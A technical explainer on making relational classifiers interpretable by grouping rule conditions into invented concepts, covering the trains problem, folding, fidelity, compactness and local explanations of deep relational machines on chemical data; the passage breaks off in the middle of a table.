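# Explaining relational classifiers by grouping their conditions into named concepts

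## Relational classifiers, their rules and after-the-fact explanations

A relational classifier assigns an object to a class based on the object's parts and the relations between them. For example, it might classify a molecule as toxic or harmless by which atoms bond to which, or recognise a house in a picture by a roof above a wall. The classifier may be a set of logical rules or a neural network. In both cases, a full explanation of why an object belongs to its class can be a long list of conditions. Researchers have tried to make these explanations easier to follow by grouping conditions into named intermediate concepts and restating the decision in terms of those concepts.

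### The trains problem

*Inductive Inference of VL Decision Rules* (Michalski and Larson, 1977) introduced the field's standard toy problem. It has ten drawings of goods trains, five eastbound and five westbound. Each train is an engine with a few cars. A car is long or short, has an open or a closed top, runs on two or three wheels, and may carry loads shaped like circles, triangles, rectangles or hexagons. The task is to find a concise rule that distinguishes the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. "Eastbound" is the target class, the class whose assignment needs explaining.

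OpenML's *INDUCE Trains Data set* (2014) records the rules that Michalski and Larson found. One is that a train goes east if it has a car that is both short and closed. Another is that a train goes east if a car with a triangular load is in front of a car with a polygonal one. Most of the problem's appeal is that a person can check either rule against the drawings in a minute. Yet a train is structured like a molecule, with parts that have their own properties and are arranged in a particular way. Researchers still use the problem. In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) generated 19,000 train-sorting tasks to test whether language models can find the hidden rule.

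Most machine learning starts from a table with one row per object and one column per attribute, but trains fit badly into such a table. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Trains* (1994) includes a version of the ten trains with 33 columns. Two columns give the number of cars and the number of different loads, twenty describe the cars at positions two to five (the engine apparently takes position one), ten record which load shapes sit on adjacent cars, and one gives the direction. Three of the ten trains have no car at position four and seven have none at position five, so those cells hold a dash.

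No column stands for "has a short closed car", which is a bigger problem than the dashes. A rule over this table has to state this condition separately for each position, as in "the car at position two is short and closed, or the car at position three is", and so on. A longer train would need new columns and a longer rule. The ten columns for adjacent loads exist only because somebody guessed in advance that adjacent loads might matter.

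Turney, in *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming*, used another method for a 1994 competition with twenty trains. Turney started from 28 properties of cars and made a yes-or-no column for each ("the train has an elliptical car"), then added 378 columns for two properties of the same car, 784 for one kind of car in front of another, and 9 for the train as a whole. The resulting table has 1,199 columns for twenty trains and no dashes. Including three properties of the same car would have added another 3,276 columns.

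### How to read a rule

Logical notation gets by without numbered positions because it uses variables for the cars:

`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)`

The part to the left of the arrow is the head, or conclusion, of the rule, which is that X is eastbound. The arrow means "if". The three conditions to its right are called literals in logic, and the commas between them mean "and". Words such as `short` are predicates, and a predicate together with its arguments is an atom. `has_car` takes two arguments because it relates a train to a car. X appears in the head and stands for any train, while Y appears only in the conditions and stands for some car. The rule means that, for every X, X is eastbound if there is a Y such that Y is a car of X, Y is short, and Y is closed. The order of the conditions does not affect the meaning.

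The repeated Y matters a great deal. Compare a rule with two car variables:

`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X, Y), has_car(X, Z), short(Y), closed(Z)`

The version with separate variables requires a short car and a closed car, but they may be different cars, so a train with a short open car and a long closed one satisfies it. In *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022) evaluated both sets of conditions on one eastbound and one westbound train. The version with the shared variable was true of the eastbound train only. The version with separate variables was true of both, so it did not distinguish them.

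All of this depends on background knowledge, the relations and definitions that a learner receives before it starts, which specify which cars a train has and what they are like. Background knowledge includes facts, such as `has_car(t1, c1_1)` and `long(c1_1)`, and may include definitions, such as Turney's definition of a closed car as one that is not open. Whatever does not follow from it usually counts as false. It also fixes the vocabulary, so if it has no predicate for colour, no rule can mention colour, even if colour is what separates the trains.

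Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that produces such rules. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes its input as three sets: background knowledge, positive examples (here the eastbound trains) and negative examples (the westbound ones). The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. Problems in chemistry have the same form. In one early application, the positive examples were pairs of drugs in which the first was more active, and the learned rules compared, among other things, the flexibility of the chemical groups at a given position on the two drugs.

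A relational feature is a yes-or-no property of a whole object, defined by a conjunction of conditions on its parts. "Has a short closed car" is one, and so are most of Turney's columns. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) gives a chemical example that holds when a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. A fixed list of such features turns any train or molecule, however many parts it has, into a row of zeros and ones that an ordinary neural network can take as input.

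### Two kinds of explanation after training

A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody makes after training, without changing the classifier. The term covers two rather different tasks.

Sometimes the classifier is already a set of rules and is hard to understand only because the rules are long. Explaining it then means restating it, for example by folding, which replaces a group of conditions with a concept that stands for them. A proof can show whether the old and new rules classify every possible train the same way.

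A neural network has no rules to restate, so the usual approach is to collect its outputs on many inputs and train a surrogate, a readable model, to reproduce them. How well the surrogate matches the network has to be measured, and the evidence covers only the inputs that were tried. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" somewhere, because if a readable model matched the original everywhere, the original would itself have been interpretable. This argument has force against surrogates but does not apply to a restated rule set, because the original was already readable and the restatement can be exact.

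Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation describes when the classifier assigns the target class to any object. A local explanation covers the prediction for one object and its neighbours, which are objects with similar features. Srinivasan and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, give two reasons for explaining a deep network locally. An exact translation of the whole network into logic may be no easier to understand than the network, and an approximate one may fail because the available predicates are too limited to express what the network computes. They follow LIME, a method that builds a readable proxy on demand for one prediction at a time.

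In their train example, a network classifies train t1 as eastbound, and also t2, the only train near it. Train t1 has a short car, a closed car and a long car, while t2 has only the first two of these features. Keeping what the trains have in common gives the local explanation that they are eastbound because each has a short car and a closed car. If a westbound train were also in the neighbourhood, the explanation would have to exclude it. The explanation doesn't cover trains further off, which may be eastbound for quite different reasons. Because a small neighbourhood contains few cases, several explanations usually fit, and choosing among them requires some other basis, such as an expert's view of which predicates are relevant.

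### Fidelity

The usual measure of whether an explanation is faithful to a classifier is fidelity:

fidelity = (cases on which explanation and classifier give the same class) / (all cases examined)

A local explanation is tested on the neighbours of the object it explains. A global one is tested on a sample from the whole range of objects, or on all of them where that is feasible. In both cases, the explanation is scored against the classifier's output rather than the correct answer.

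Suppose a railway sends a train east exactly when it carries a triangular load. A network trained on an unrepresentative sample instead outputs "east" for trains with a short closed car, and the explanation of the network is "east if there is a short closed car, otherwise west".

| Train | Short closed car | Triangular load | True direction | Network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | east | east | east |
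| B | yes | no | west | east | east |
| C | no | yes | east | west | west |
| D | no | no | west | west | west |
| E | yes | yes | east | east | east |

The explanation agrees with the network on all five trains, so its fidelity is 1, though both are wrong about B and C. The rule "east if there is a triangular load" is right about every train, but its fidelity is only 3/5, so it is a bad explanation of this network. Fidelity and accuracy can also differ outside toy examples. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers and found that some surrogates closely matched a network but predicted the data worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

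A fidelity figure also depends heavily on the cases used to calculate it. In Turney's competition, the East-West Challenge, the organisers sorted twenty trains by a hidden rule, Theory X: a train is eastbound if some car is short and closed, or if some car carries a circle and a car nearer the engine carries a triangle. One entrant, Stuart Inglis, submitted an unrelated rule that tests whether the third car from the rear carries a kind of load that the second from the rear lacks. It agreed with Theory X on all twenty trains. When Turney compared the two rules on 100 other trains, they agreed on only 50, the number expected from tossing a coin. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the choice of cases explicit by defining fidelity relative to a stated distribution of inputs.

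An explanation can have high fidelity on well-chosen cases and still may not rely on the same conditions as the classifier. If every short closed car in the sample happened to carry a circle, and no other car did, a rule about circles would match the network in the table perfectly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares open language models with closed ones, reports that agreement in predictions did not imply that the same parts of the input influenced both models' predictions. When fidelity is below 1, the reader also rarely knows which cases the explanation gets wrong. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, and is therefore wrong 10% of the time.

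### Compactness

Compactness is the size of an explanation. A simple measure is the number of atoms, which are rule heads and conditions. The rule about short closed cars has one head and three conditions, so its size is 4. If an explanation introduces a named concept, the head and conditions of the rule defining it also count.

Other papers count rule size differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Helff and colleagues leave out the head and conditions such as `has_car`, which only link a car to its train, so they would give the same rule a length of 2. The East-West Challenge added up clauses, atoms and the terms inside the atoms, which gives 7 for the three conditions alone.

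Some rules can be shortened without changing their meaning. Cropper and Cerna (2025) show in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* that a learner can discard any rule in which one condition is implied by the others, because a shorter rule with the same meaning exists. For example, Turney's list of predicates defines `open` and `no_roof` identically, so removing one of them from a rule that tests a car for both doesn't change how the rule classifies any train.

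The 1994 *East-West Challenge* gave early reason to doubt that shorter rules are easier to understand. According to the official results, the accepted rules ranged in size from 16 to 43, although all separated the same twenty trains. The winning rule, a program by Bernhard Pfahringer, had size 16 and referred to itself in its own conditions. In *On the Rails*, Michie (1994) rewrote it as a procedure that starts at the last car and works towards the engine, and then offered a "more brain-friendly" version in English. Michie also scored rules by how many words they took to state in plain English. Two rules that tied at 18 words had sizes of 16 and 22 as programs. In a letter to some of the entrants that October, Michie called the discrepancy between program size and "true cognitive complexity" central to the whole enterprise of machine learning.

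An explanation that groups conditions into concepts can be evaluated on three points. The first is whether it assigns the same classes as the classifier, and on which cases this has been checked. The second is whether it is shorter, counting the definitions of the new concepts. The third is whether it helps readers, which only an experiment with people can show. The usual test is how accurately they classify new cases after studying the explanation.

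## Grouping the conditions of a rule: a worked example with trains

Four conditions are enough to show how grouping works and how it goes wrong. In the 2018 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues use a rule of this form, with numbers where the version below has readable names:

`eastbound(X) ← has_short_car(X), has_closed_car(X), has_three_wheeled_car(X), has_triangular_load(X)`

The example doesn't define the second feature, so `has_closed_car` is one possible reading of it. Each condition is a relational feature defined in the background knowledge. For instance, `has_short_car(X)` holds if X has a car Y and Y is short. The rule is a flat explanation because it uses only features that the learner already had.

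### Folding and unfolding

To fold the rule, pick a group of conditions, define a new predicate that holds exactly when all of them hold, and put the new predicate in their place. Folding the conditions in pairs gives a structured explanation:

```
eastbound(X) ← group_a(X), group_b(X)
group_a(X) ← has_short_car(X), has_closed_car(X)
group_b(X) ← has_three_wheeled_car(X), has_triangular_load(X)
```

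Unfolding reverses a fold. It replaces `group_a(X)` in the top rule with the two conditions that define it, does the same for `group_b(X)`, and deletes the two definitions. This restores the original flat rule exactly. Unfolding is also a practical way to check a fold, by seeing whether the old program reappears when the new one is unfolded. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) calls this the reversibility test.

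Logically, the conditions could just as well be grouped differently. The procedure in the 2018 paper splits them into two or more blocks, at least one of which has more than one condition, and invents a concept for each block. Four conditions allow seven such splits into two blocks and six into three, so this short rule has thirteen structured explanations. They all unfold to the same flat rule, so any given train gets the same classification from each of them.

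### When a fold leaves every prediction unchanged

The fold above cannot change which trains the rule classifies as eastbound. `group_a` has a single definition, and anything that does not follow from the program counts as false, so `group_a` is true of exactly those trains that have a short car and a closed car. This kind of structuring therefore preserves fidelity, as Srinivasan and colleagues prove. If the flat explanation agrees with a neural network on 80% of cases, the structured one agrees with it on the same 80%.

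For folds in general, the 2018 paper lists four requirements:

1. The group in the rule must match the definition of the concept, apart from the names of variables.
2. If a variable appears in the conditions of the definition but not in its head, the corresponding variable in the rule must appear only inside the group.
3. Two different variables of this kind must correspond to two different variables in the rule.
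4. The concept must have only one definition.

A concept built from properties of the whole train automatically meets all four requirements, because its only variable is X. They start to matter when a concept groups conditions on the cars.

### The shared-variable error

Take the rule about short closed cars from the trains problem:

`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)`

The conditions `has_car(X, Y), short(Y)` look like the definition of `has_short_car(X)`, so it is tempting to fold them. But the rule uses Y again in `closed(Y)`, outside the group, which violates the second requirement. Folding anyway leaves `has_short_car(X), closed(Y)`, in which Y no longer has any connection to the train. Any train with a short car now counts as eastbound, provided that something somewhere is closed. The natural repair is to write:

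`eastbound(X) ← has_short_car(X), has_closed_car(X)`

This ties the closed car back to the train but not to the short car, so the two may be different cars.

The mistake is easy to make, and Srinivasan and colleagues make it in an early example in their 2018 paper, several pages before the list of requirements that rules it out. They define the two features and then rewrite the short-closed-car rule as the conjunction of the two. The original rule rejects the westbound train from their 2022 paper, but the rewritten rule accepts it.

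Unfolding reveals the error only if each definition gets fresh variable names. Both feature definitions use Y, but the two Ys are unrelated. Pasting the definitions into the rule unchanged gives `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Y), closed(Y)`, which looks like the original with one condition repeated. Renaming Y to Z in the second definition gives `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)`, which clearly differs from the original.

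The rewritten rule accepts every train the original accepted, and possibly more, because every train with a short closed car has both a short car and a closed car. Someone who tested it only on trains that the classifier labels eastbound would therefore never notice the error.

There are two safe ways to group these conditions. One is to fold all three into a single concept, "has a short closed car". The other is to keep the car as an argument of the concept, so that the rest of the rule can still refer to it:

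```
eastbound(X) ← short_car_of(X, Y), closed(Y)
short_car_of(X, Y) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y)
```

In the four-condition rule, the short car, the closed car, the three-wheeled car and the car with the triangular load may be four different cars. Reading `group_a` as "has a short closed car" would add a requirement that the rule doesn't contain, that the short car and the closed car are the same car.

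### Counting atoms

The flat rule has one head and four conditions, so its size is 5. The structured version has three rules of three atoms each, so its size is 9. Each concept used once adds two atoms, the head of its definition and its mention in the rule above. Splitting the four conditions into three blocks would bring the total to 11. Grouping the conditions of a single rule therefore never shortens the whole explanation. The top rule shrinks from 5 atoms to 3, but this helps only a reader who already knows what the concepts mean.

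Savings come from reuse. Suppose that n rules contain the same group of m conditions. Written out in full, the group takes up nm atoms. After folding, each rule mentions the concept once, which takes n atoms, and the definition takes m + 1. The saving is

nm − n − (m + 1) = n(m − 1) − (m + 1)

With n = 1, as in the train example, the saving is −2 atoms whatever the value of m. A concept with two conditions saves n − 3 atoms, so using it three times leaves the total number of atoms unchanged, and using it four or more times reduces the total.

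| Conditions in the concept | Saving with n uses | First use at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n − 3 | fourth |
| 3 | 2n − 4 | third |
| 4 | 3n − 5 | second |
| 5 | 4n − 6 | second |

An example in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation* (Liu, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) fits the formula. It starts with four rules of five atoms each, 20 in all. Three of the rules share three conditions, so defining a concept for those conditions saves 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 atoms and reduces the total to 18. A looser concept, also with three conditions, fits all four rules and reduces the total to 16.

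### Concepts with alternatives

Much larger savings are possible when a concept has more than one definition. The standard illustration comes from family relations. If the background knowledge contains only `mother` and `father`, a definition of great-grandparent needs a separate rule for each line of descent, beginning with

`great_grandparent(A, B) ← mother(A, C), mother(C, D), mother(D, B)`

There are two choices at each of three steps, which makes 8 rules of 4 atoms, or 32 atoms. With a concept for "parent", three rules and 8 atoms are enough:

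```
great_grandparent(A, B) ← parent(A, C), parent(C, D), parent(D, B)
parent(A, B) ← mother(A, B)
parent(A, B) ← father(A, B)
```

The flat version doubles its number of rules with every generation, while the structured version gains one atom.

| Relation | Flat | With "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 4 rules, 12 atoms | 3 rules, 7 atoms |
| Great-grandparent | 8 rules, 32 atoms | 3 rules, 8 atoms |
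| Great-great-grandparent | 16 rules, 80 atoms | 3 rules, 9 atoms |

`parent` has two definitions, so it fails the fourth requirement above and needs another kind of fold, which merges several rules into one. *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (2026) allows this only if every definition of the concept has a matching rule in the original program, these rules are otherwise identical, and no other rule defines the concept.

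The eight rules meet this requirement, one step at a time. In two of them, C is D's mother and D is B's mother, and the only difference is whether A is C's mother or father. These two merge into one rule that begins with `parent(A, C)`. Merging the other pairs in the same way leaves four rules. Merging at the middle step leaves two, and merging at the last step leaves one.

Suppose that a learner found only seven of the eight rules, because the training data contained no example of a father's father's father. The rule for a father's father's mother has no rule to merge with at the first step, so it stays as it is. Merging rules wherever possible leaves three rules for great-grandparent plus the two definitions of `parent`. Together these contain 16 atoms, compared with 28 in the original seven rules, and they classify every pair of people the same way.

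The tidy version with 8 atoms also accepts a father's father's father, whom the learned rules reject. It defines great-grandparent better than the learned rules do, but it is wrong as an explanation of this classifier and hides the defect that a reader would most want to know about.

Merged rules hide which line of descent applied in a particular case. *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* shows how to recover this information by checking which definition of the concept the proof used and substituting the corresponding original rule. If `parent(A, C)` held because A is C's mother, the recovered explanation has `mother(A, C)` instead.

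### How programs choose the groups

A program that groups conditions has to decide when to introduce a concept, how many arguments to give it and whether it is worth having. Cropper and Dumančić report these three difficulties from earlier work by Stefan Kramer, and add that most early attempts to automate the job failed. Researchers settled early on size as the measure of a concept's worth. Stephen Muggleton's 1987 system Duce judged new predicates by how far they compressed a set of rules.

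In 1988 Muggleton and Wray Buntine introduced inverse resolution. Resolution is a step of deduction that combines two rules into a third. Unfolding is an instance of resolution that combines a rule mentioning a concept with the concept's definition to give a rule without the concept. Inverse resolution works backwards from the resulting rules to a concept and definitions that could have produced them. If several rules for the same class agree on some conditions and differ on the rest, it proposes a concept for the part that differs, with one definition per rule, which is how "parent" arises. If rules share a group of conditions, it proposes a concept for the shared group. The approach could invent predicates, but nobody showed that it would always find a suitable one where one existed. Cropper and Dumančić attributed this partly to the lack of any limit on the rules it had to consider.

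In *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*, Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020) treat the choice as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the smallest program that unfolds to the same rules. Their system, Knorf, works on rules that a learner has already produced, so it could in principle be used to explain them.

Knorf first unfolds all the rules until only the given predicates remain. It then collects candidate concepts by taking small groups of conditions from single rules, two or three at a time in the experiments, and keeps only groups whose conditions are linked by shared variables. It discards every candidate that would not reduce the total size, which by the saving formula above means any with n(m − 1) no greater than m + 1. Knorf folds the remaining candidates into the rules in every possible way, then repeats the procedure on the folded rules so that new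 concepts can build on earlier ones. Finally, a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that finds the best combination of choices under given restrictions, selects the concepts and folds that make the total size smallest. It also penalises groups that still occur in more than one place.

Requiring programs to unfold to the same rules is stricter than necessary. Two programs can agree on every input and still unfold differently, for example when one contains a redundant condition. But no procedure can decide in general whether two logic programs agree on every input, whereas comparing unfolded rules is straightforward. The stricter test may exclude a smaller equivalent program, but any program that passes makes the same predictions as the original.

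Knorf would leave the four-condition train rule unchanged, because each group of conditions occurs only once and naming one would make the program larger. It would not find "parent" either, since it gives each invented concept exactly one definition. A system that invents predicates during learning can find it. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) describes POPPI, which proposes complete programs, tests them on examples and uses each failure to rule out others. The paper illustrates predicate invention with the grandparent relation, where a learner uses a predicate called `inv` that a person can recognise as "parent". Cropper and Morel also judge inventions by size, and count one as useful only if a solution with the new predicate has fewer atoms than any solution without it.

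Dumančić and colleagues tested whether Knorf helps machine learners. They gave a learner called Metagol background knowledge from up to 4,000 practice tasks, either unchanged or restructured by Knorf, and set it 130 text-editing problems, such as turning a full name into initials. Accuracy was eventually four times as high with the restructured knowledge. On tasks that involved stacking Lego bricks, restructuring helped when there was a lot of background knowledge but slightly hurt performance when there was little. The tests did not measure whether people find the concepts useful, and the researchers name readability as one of the properties that future work might optimise instead of size.

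Later work shows how far the two can diverge. Liu and colleagues prove that finding the smallest program is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed can grow explosively with the size of the rule set. Their system, MaxRefactor, nevertheless beats Knorf. On 196 text-editing programs, its best version achieved compression rates 30% to 60% higher than Knorf's. Part of the improvement comes from concepts whose conditions share no variables at all. One of the paper's examples has five conditions and seven arguments. The equivalent for trains would be:

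`aux(Y, Z) ← short(Y), closed(Z)`

This holds for any two cars where one is short and the other is closed. A rule about a short closed car would use it as `aux(Y, Y)`, repeating the argument so that both conditions apply to the same car. The fold is exact, and Liu and colleagues prove that restricting the search to concepts like this, whose conditions are not linked, never makes the best program larger. But `aux` describes neither a kind of car nor a kind of train, and it is hard to find a useful name for it.

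The gains on real rules can also be modest. MaxRefactor took less than five minutes to reduce a set of drug-interaction rules from 700 atoms to 630, but needed more than 40 hours to establish that the minimum was 623, a reduction of 11%. The experiments allowed it at most two new concepts per program. A recent alternative, described in *ADVENT* (2026), replaces the exhaustive search with a language model that proposes new predicates and a logic engine that tests them on examples.

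### Shortening an explanation by giving up fidelity

All the folds that pass the checks above are exact. An explanation can be much shorter if it doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a classifier labels 20 of 100 trains eastbound, and the four-condition rule agrees with it on every train. Deleting `has_three_wheeled_car(X)` makes the rule easier to satisfy, so it still covers those 20 trains but also covers 6 that the classifier labels westbound. Its fidelity is therefore 94/100.

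| Explanation | Atoms | Trains it calls eastbound | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rule | 5 | 20 | 100% |
| Two concepts | 9 | 20 | 100% |
| Flat rule without the three-wheeled car | 4 | 26 | 94% |
| No rule, so every train is westbound | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The last row is a baseline for the 94%, since an explanation with no content already agrees with the classifier on 80 trains. All six of the shortened rule's errors are among the 26 trains it calls eastbound, so a reader who applies it and gets "eastbound" will disagree with the classifier 23% of the time. Unfolding also cannot restore the deleted condition.

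A surrogate for an opaque model involves a choice, when it is built, between simpler rules and closer agreement with the model. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a decision tree, at most three tests deep, that stands in for an XGBoost model, a large collection of trees whose outputs are added together. The small tree agreed with the model on 92.1% of held-out cases. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be more complex.

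*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) measures the trade-off between size and agreement for explanations that are sets of features, with no rule attached. A set's error is the probability that the classifier gives different classes to two random inputs that agree on every feature in the set. This error is zero if the set contains every feature that affects the classifier's output. Koriche and Bounia trained a small neural network on each of nine tabular datasets and looked for the best sets of one to five features.

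| Data | Error with 3 features | Error with 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.326 | 0.249 |
| Mushrooms | 0.235 | 0.183 |
| Bank marketing | 0.051 | 0.047 |

Two more features halve the error on the diabetes data and make almost no difference on the bank data. Most customers in the bank data belong to one class, so even a poor explanation scores well there, as with the westbound trains.

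This error is related to one minus fidelity, but not equal to it. Suppose that, among inputs that agree on the chosen features, the network puts 90% in one class. The best surrogate that uses only those features always predicts that class, so it disagrees with the network on 10% of the inputs. Two random inputs from the group get different classes with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In general, the disagreement of the best such surrogate lies between half the error and all of it. For tic-tac-toe, a surrogate that uses the best three squares could therefore reach a fidelity between 67% and 84%, and one that uses five squares between 75% and 88%. These figures assume that the contents of each square are drawn independently, which produces many boards that could never occur in a game. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their method ignores dependencies between features. This is a serious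 limitation for relational data, where the parts of an object constrain one another.

Agreement does not always improve steadily as an explanation grows. In one artificial test, a single feature determined the class for half of the inputs, and for the rest the class depended on whether an odd or even number of certain hidden features held. The error was 0.25 with the single feature alone, stayed at that level when some of the hidden features were added, and fell to zero when all of them were. A greedy method, which adds one feature at a time as long as the error falls, stopped at 0.25 in 28 of the 30 runs with explanations of three or more features. The paper's method found the full set every time.

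When two explanations come from different methods, the shorter one can also be more faithful. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph. On Cora, a standard dataset of linked scientific papers, one method produced 77 rules with a fidelity of 90.7%, while the other produced 318 rules with a fidelity of 78.6%.

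## Explaining single predictions about molecules made by a neural network

Folding needs a rule to start from, and a neural network does not supply one. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines* (submitted in 2018, published in 2019), Srinivasan and colleagues describe a program that takes a network's prediction about a molecule and searches for a short rule that agrees with the network on similar molecules. The program then tries to divide the rule's conditions between two invented concepts. They ran it on seven sets of chemical data.

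### Networks that take relational features as input

The networks are deep relational machines, a term Huma Lodhi introduced in 2013. A deep relational machine is a neural network with several hidden layers in which every input stands for a relational feature. Each feature is defined in logic, so a reader can look up what an input means, which is not possible with a single pixel of a photograph.

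Lodhi let an ILP system choose the features. There are usually far too many possible features to list, so Srinivasan and colleagues draw them at random. Applied to trains, their procedure works like this:

1. Pick a training example at random, such as train t1.
2. List what the background knowledge implies about it, up to a fixed depth: it has a certain car, that car is short, and so on.
3. Take a random selection of these conditions, put variables in place of the particular train and cars, and make the result a new feature.
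4. Discard the feature if an equivalent one with the same number of conditions is already on the list.

The program makes at most 10,000 draws. Every feature starts from a real example, so the program never produces one like "has a car that is both open and closed". The finished networks had between about 200 and 7,100 inputs, but only three or four hidden layers of 6 to 15 units each. Because the program draws features at random, it doesn't select them for being easy to understand, and the explanations can use only these features.

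### Finding a rule that fits the neighbours

The local approach comes from LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients indicate how important each feature is. According to *ABLE* (2025), the quality of the linear model depends largely on the quality of the altered copies.

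Altered copies of an example can be impossible when the features are relational, because one feature may imply another. For example, if a network has one input for "has a short car" and another for "has a short closed car", switching the first off while the second stays on describes a train that cannot exist. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore use only real molecules from the training set, which also ensures that every explanation rests on data the network learned from.

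*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, reports that LIME's explanations can also change from one run to the next, partly because the copies are random. In the experiments in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), LIME's local error was larger and varied more than that of a newer variant, HF-LIME. Using a fixed set of training molecules removes the randomness of the copies, but it limits the program to however many similar molecules the training set contains.

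To explain a prediction, the program first collects the active features, which are those true of the molecule. In one example about cancer-causing chemicals, the network had 2,196 inputs, of which 397 were active. The explanation can include only active features, so it cannot mention a ring that the molecule lacks.

Next, the program finds the molecule's neighbours. These are the training molecules whose rows of zeros and ones differ from the molecule's row in at most 5 places (10 in a second version of the experiment). The program runs the network on the neighbours and notes which ones the network puts in the same class as the molecule.

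It then searches for the conjunction of active features that best reproduces the network's classes. Suppose that the network calls a train eastbound, that the train has all four features in the table below, and that it has these five neighbours:

| Neighbour | Short car | Closed car | Three-wheeled car | Triangular load | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | east |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | east |
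| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | east |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | west |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | west |

A rule that requires all four features has a fidelity of only 2/5, because no neighbour has all four and the rule therefore classifies every neighbour as westbound. "Has a short car" and "has a closed car" each score 4/5 alone, and together they score 5/5. Adding the three-wheeled car as a third condition lowers the score to 3/5.

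Trying every combination of features is impractical for a real molecule. With 397 active features, there are 78,606 pairs and more than 10 million triples. The program instead uses a beam search, which here keeps only the five most promising candidates at each step.

### Why the split can wait until last

Once the program has a flat rule, it can look for a way to split the conditions between two invented features. It can do this last because the fold is exact, as it was for the four-condition train rule. The structured explanation assigns the molecule's class to the same neighbours as the flat rule, so it has the same fidelity, whichever network and neighbours are involved and however well the flat rule fits. The program can therefore choose the flat rules with the highest fidelity and then compare ways of splitting them without measuring fidelity again. A rule with n conditions has 2ⁿ⁻¹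 − 1 splits into two blocks, or 15 for five conditions, and a joint search would have to consider all of them for every candidate rule.

Searching in two stages also requires a fixed order of priorities. Srinivasan and colleagues rank explanations by fidelity first and use an expert's preferences only to break ties. They considered combining the two into one Bayesian score. That would require a prior probability for every explanation, and they doubted that the usual formula, which halves the probability for each unit of length, reflects what an expert finds relevant.

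One drawback of the dictionary order is that even the smallest gain in fidelity outweighs any preference. An explanation that matches 20 of 20 neighbours using obscure atomic charges beats one that matches 19 using a chemical group that every toxicologist knows.

### Ranking explanations by relevance

The expert, Ross King of the University of Manchester, ranked the predicates for each dataset by their relevance to the problem. For cancer-causing chemicals, atoms and bonds are at level 1, functional groups and rings at level 2, known warning signs of carcinogenicity at level 3, and genetic test results at level 4. King thought a hypothesis was more probable if its predicates were relevant and related to each other. He thought too many hypotheses "mix apples and oranges together", although a learner may do this because it lacks the predicates to express something better.

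The trains example shows how a ranking of predicates becomes a ranking of explanations. Suppose an expert puts `short` and `closed` at level 2, and wheels and loads at level 1. Each feature gets an interval from the lowest to the highest level of the predicates in its definition, so "has a short car" gets [2,2] and "has a triangular load" gets [1,1]. A flat rule gets one interval that spans all its features, so the rule with all four conditions gets [1,2].

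A structured explanation gets one interval for each invented feature. Grouping the short car with the closed car, and the three-wheeled car with the triangular load, gives [2,2] and [1,1]. To compare two explanations, the method uses two definitions:

- One interval is at least as high as another if its lower end is at least as high and its upper end is too.
- Explanation B ranks at least as high as explanation A if, for every interval in A, B has some interval that is at least as high.

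The flat rule's interval, [1,2], is lower than [2,2], so this split ranks above the flat rule. A structured explanation can never rank below the flat rule it came from, because one of its blocks must contain the highest-ranked feature, and that block's interval is at least as high as the flat rule's. But some splits rank no higher than the flat rule. The table applies the definitions to all seven ways of splitting the four conditions into two blocks.

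| Blocks | Intervals | Compared with the flat rule |
|---|---|---|
| short, closed / wheels, load | [2,2], [1,1] | higher |
| short / closed, wheels, load | [2,2], [1,2] | higher |
| closed / short, wheels, load | [2,2], [1,2] | higher |
| short, wheels / closed, load | [1,2], [1,2] | equal |
| short, load / closed, wheels | [1,2], [1,2] | equal |
| wheels / short, closed, load | [1,1], [1,2] | equal |
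| load / short, closed, wheels | [1,1], [1,2] | equal |

The top three splits tie, but only the first sorts the conditions the way the expert would. The other two separate out a single top-ranked feature and leave the rest mixed together. They tie with the first because the comparison requires only one high interval and doesn't use the other intervals.

Oddly, low-ranked conditions also stop counting against a rule in the ranking once the rule is split. Among flat rules, "short car and closed car" scores [2,2] and beats the rule with all four conditions, which scores [1,2]. After the longer rule is split, the two explanations tie, even though the longer one still includes the wheels and the triangular load.

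The same thing happens in the paper's main chemical example, where the network correctly predicted that a compound was carcinogenic. The flat explanation has five conditions and perfect fidelity:

| Feature | What the molecule must have | Levels |
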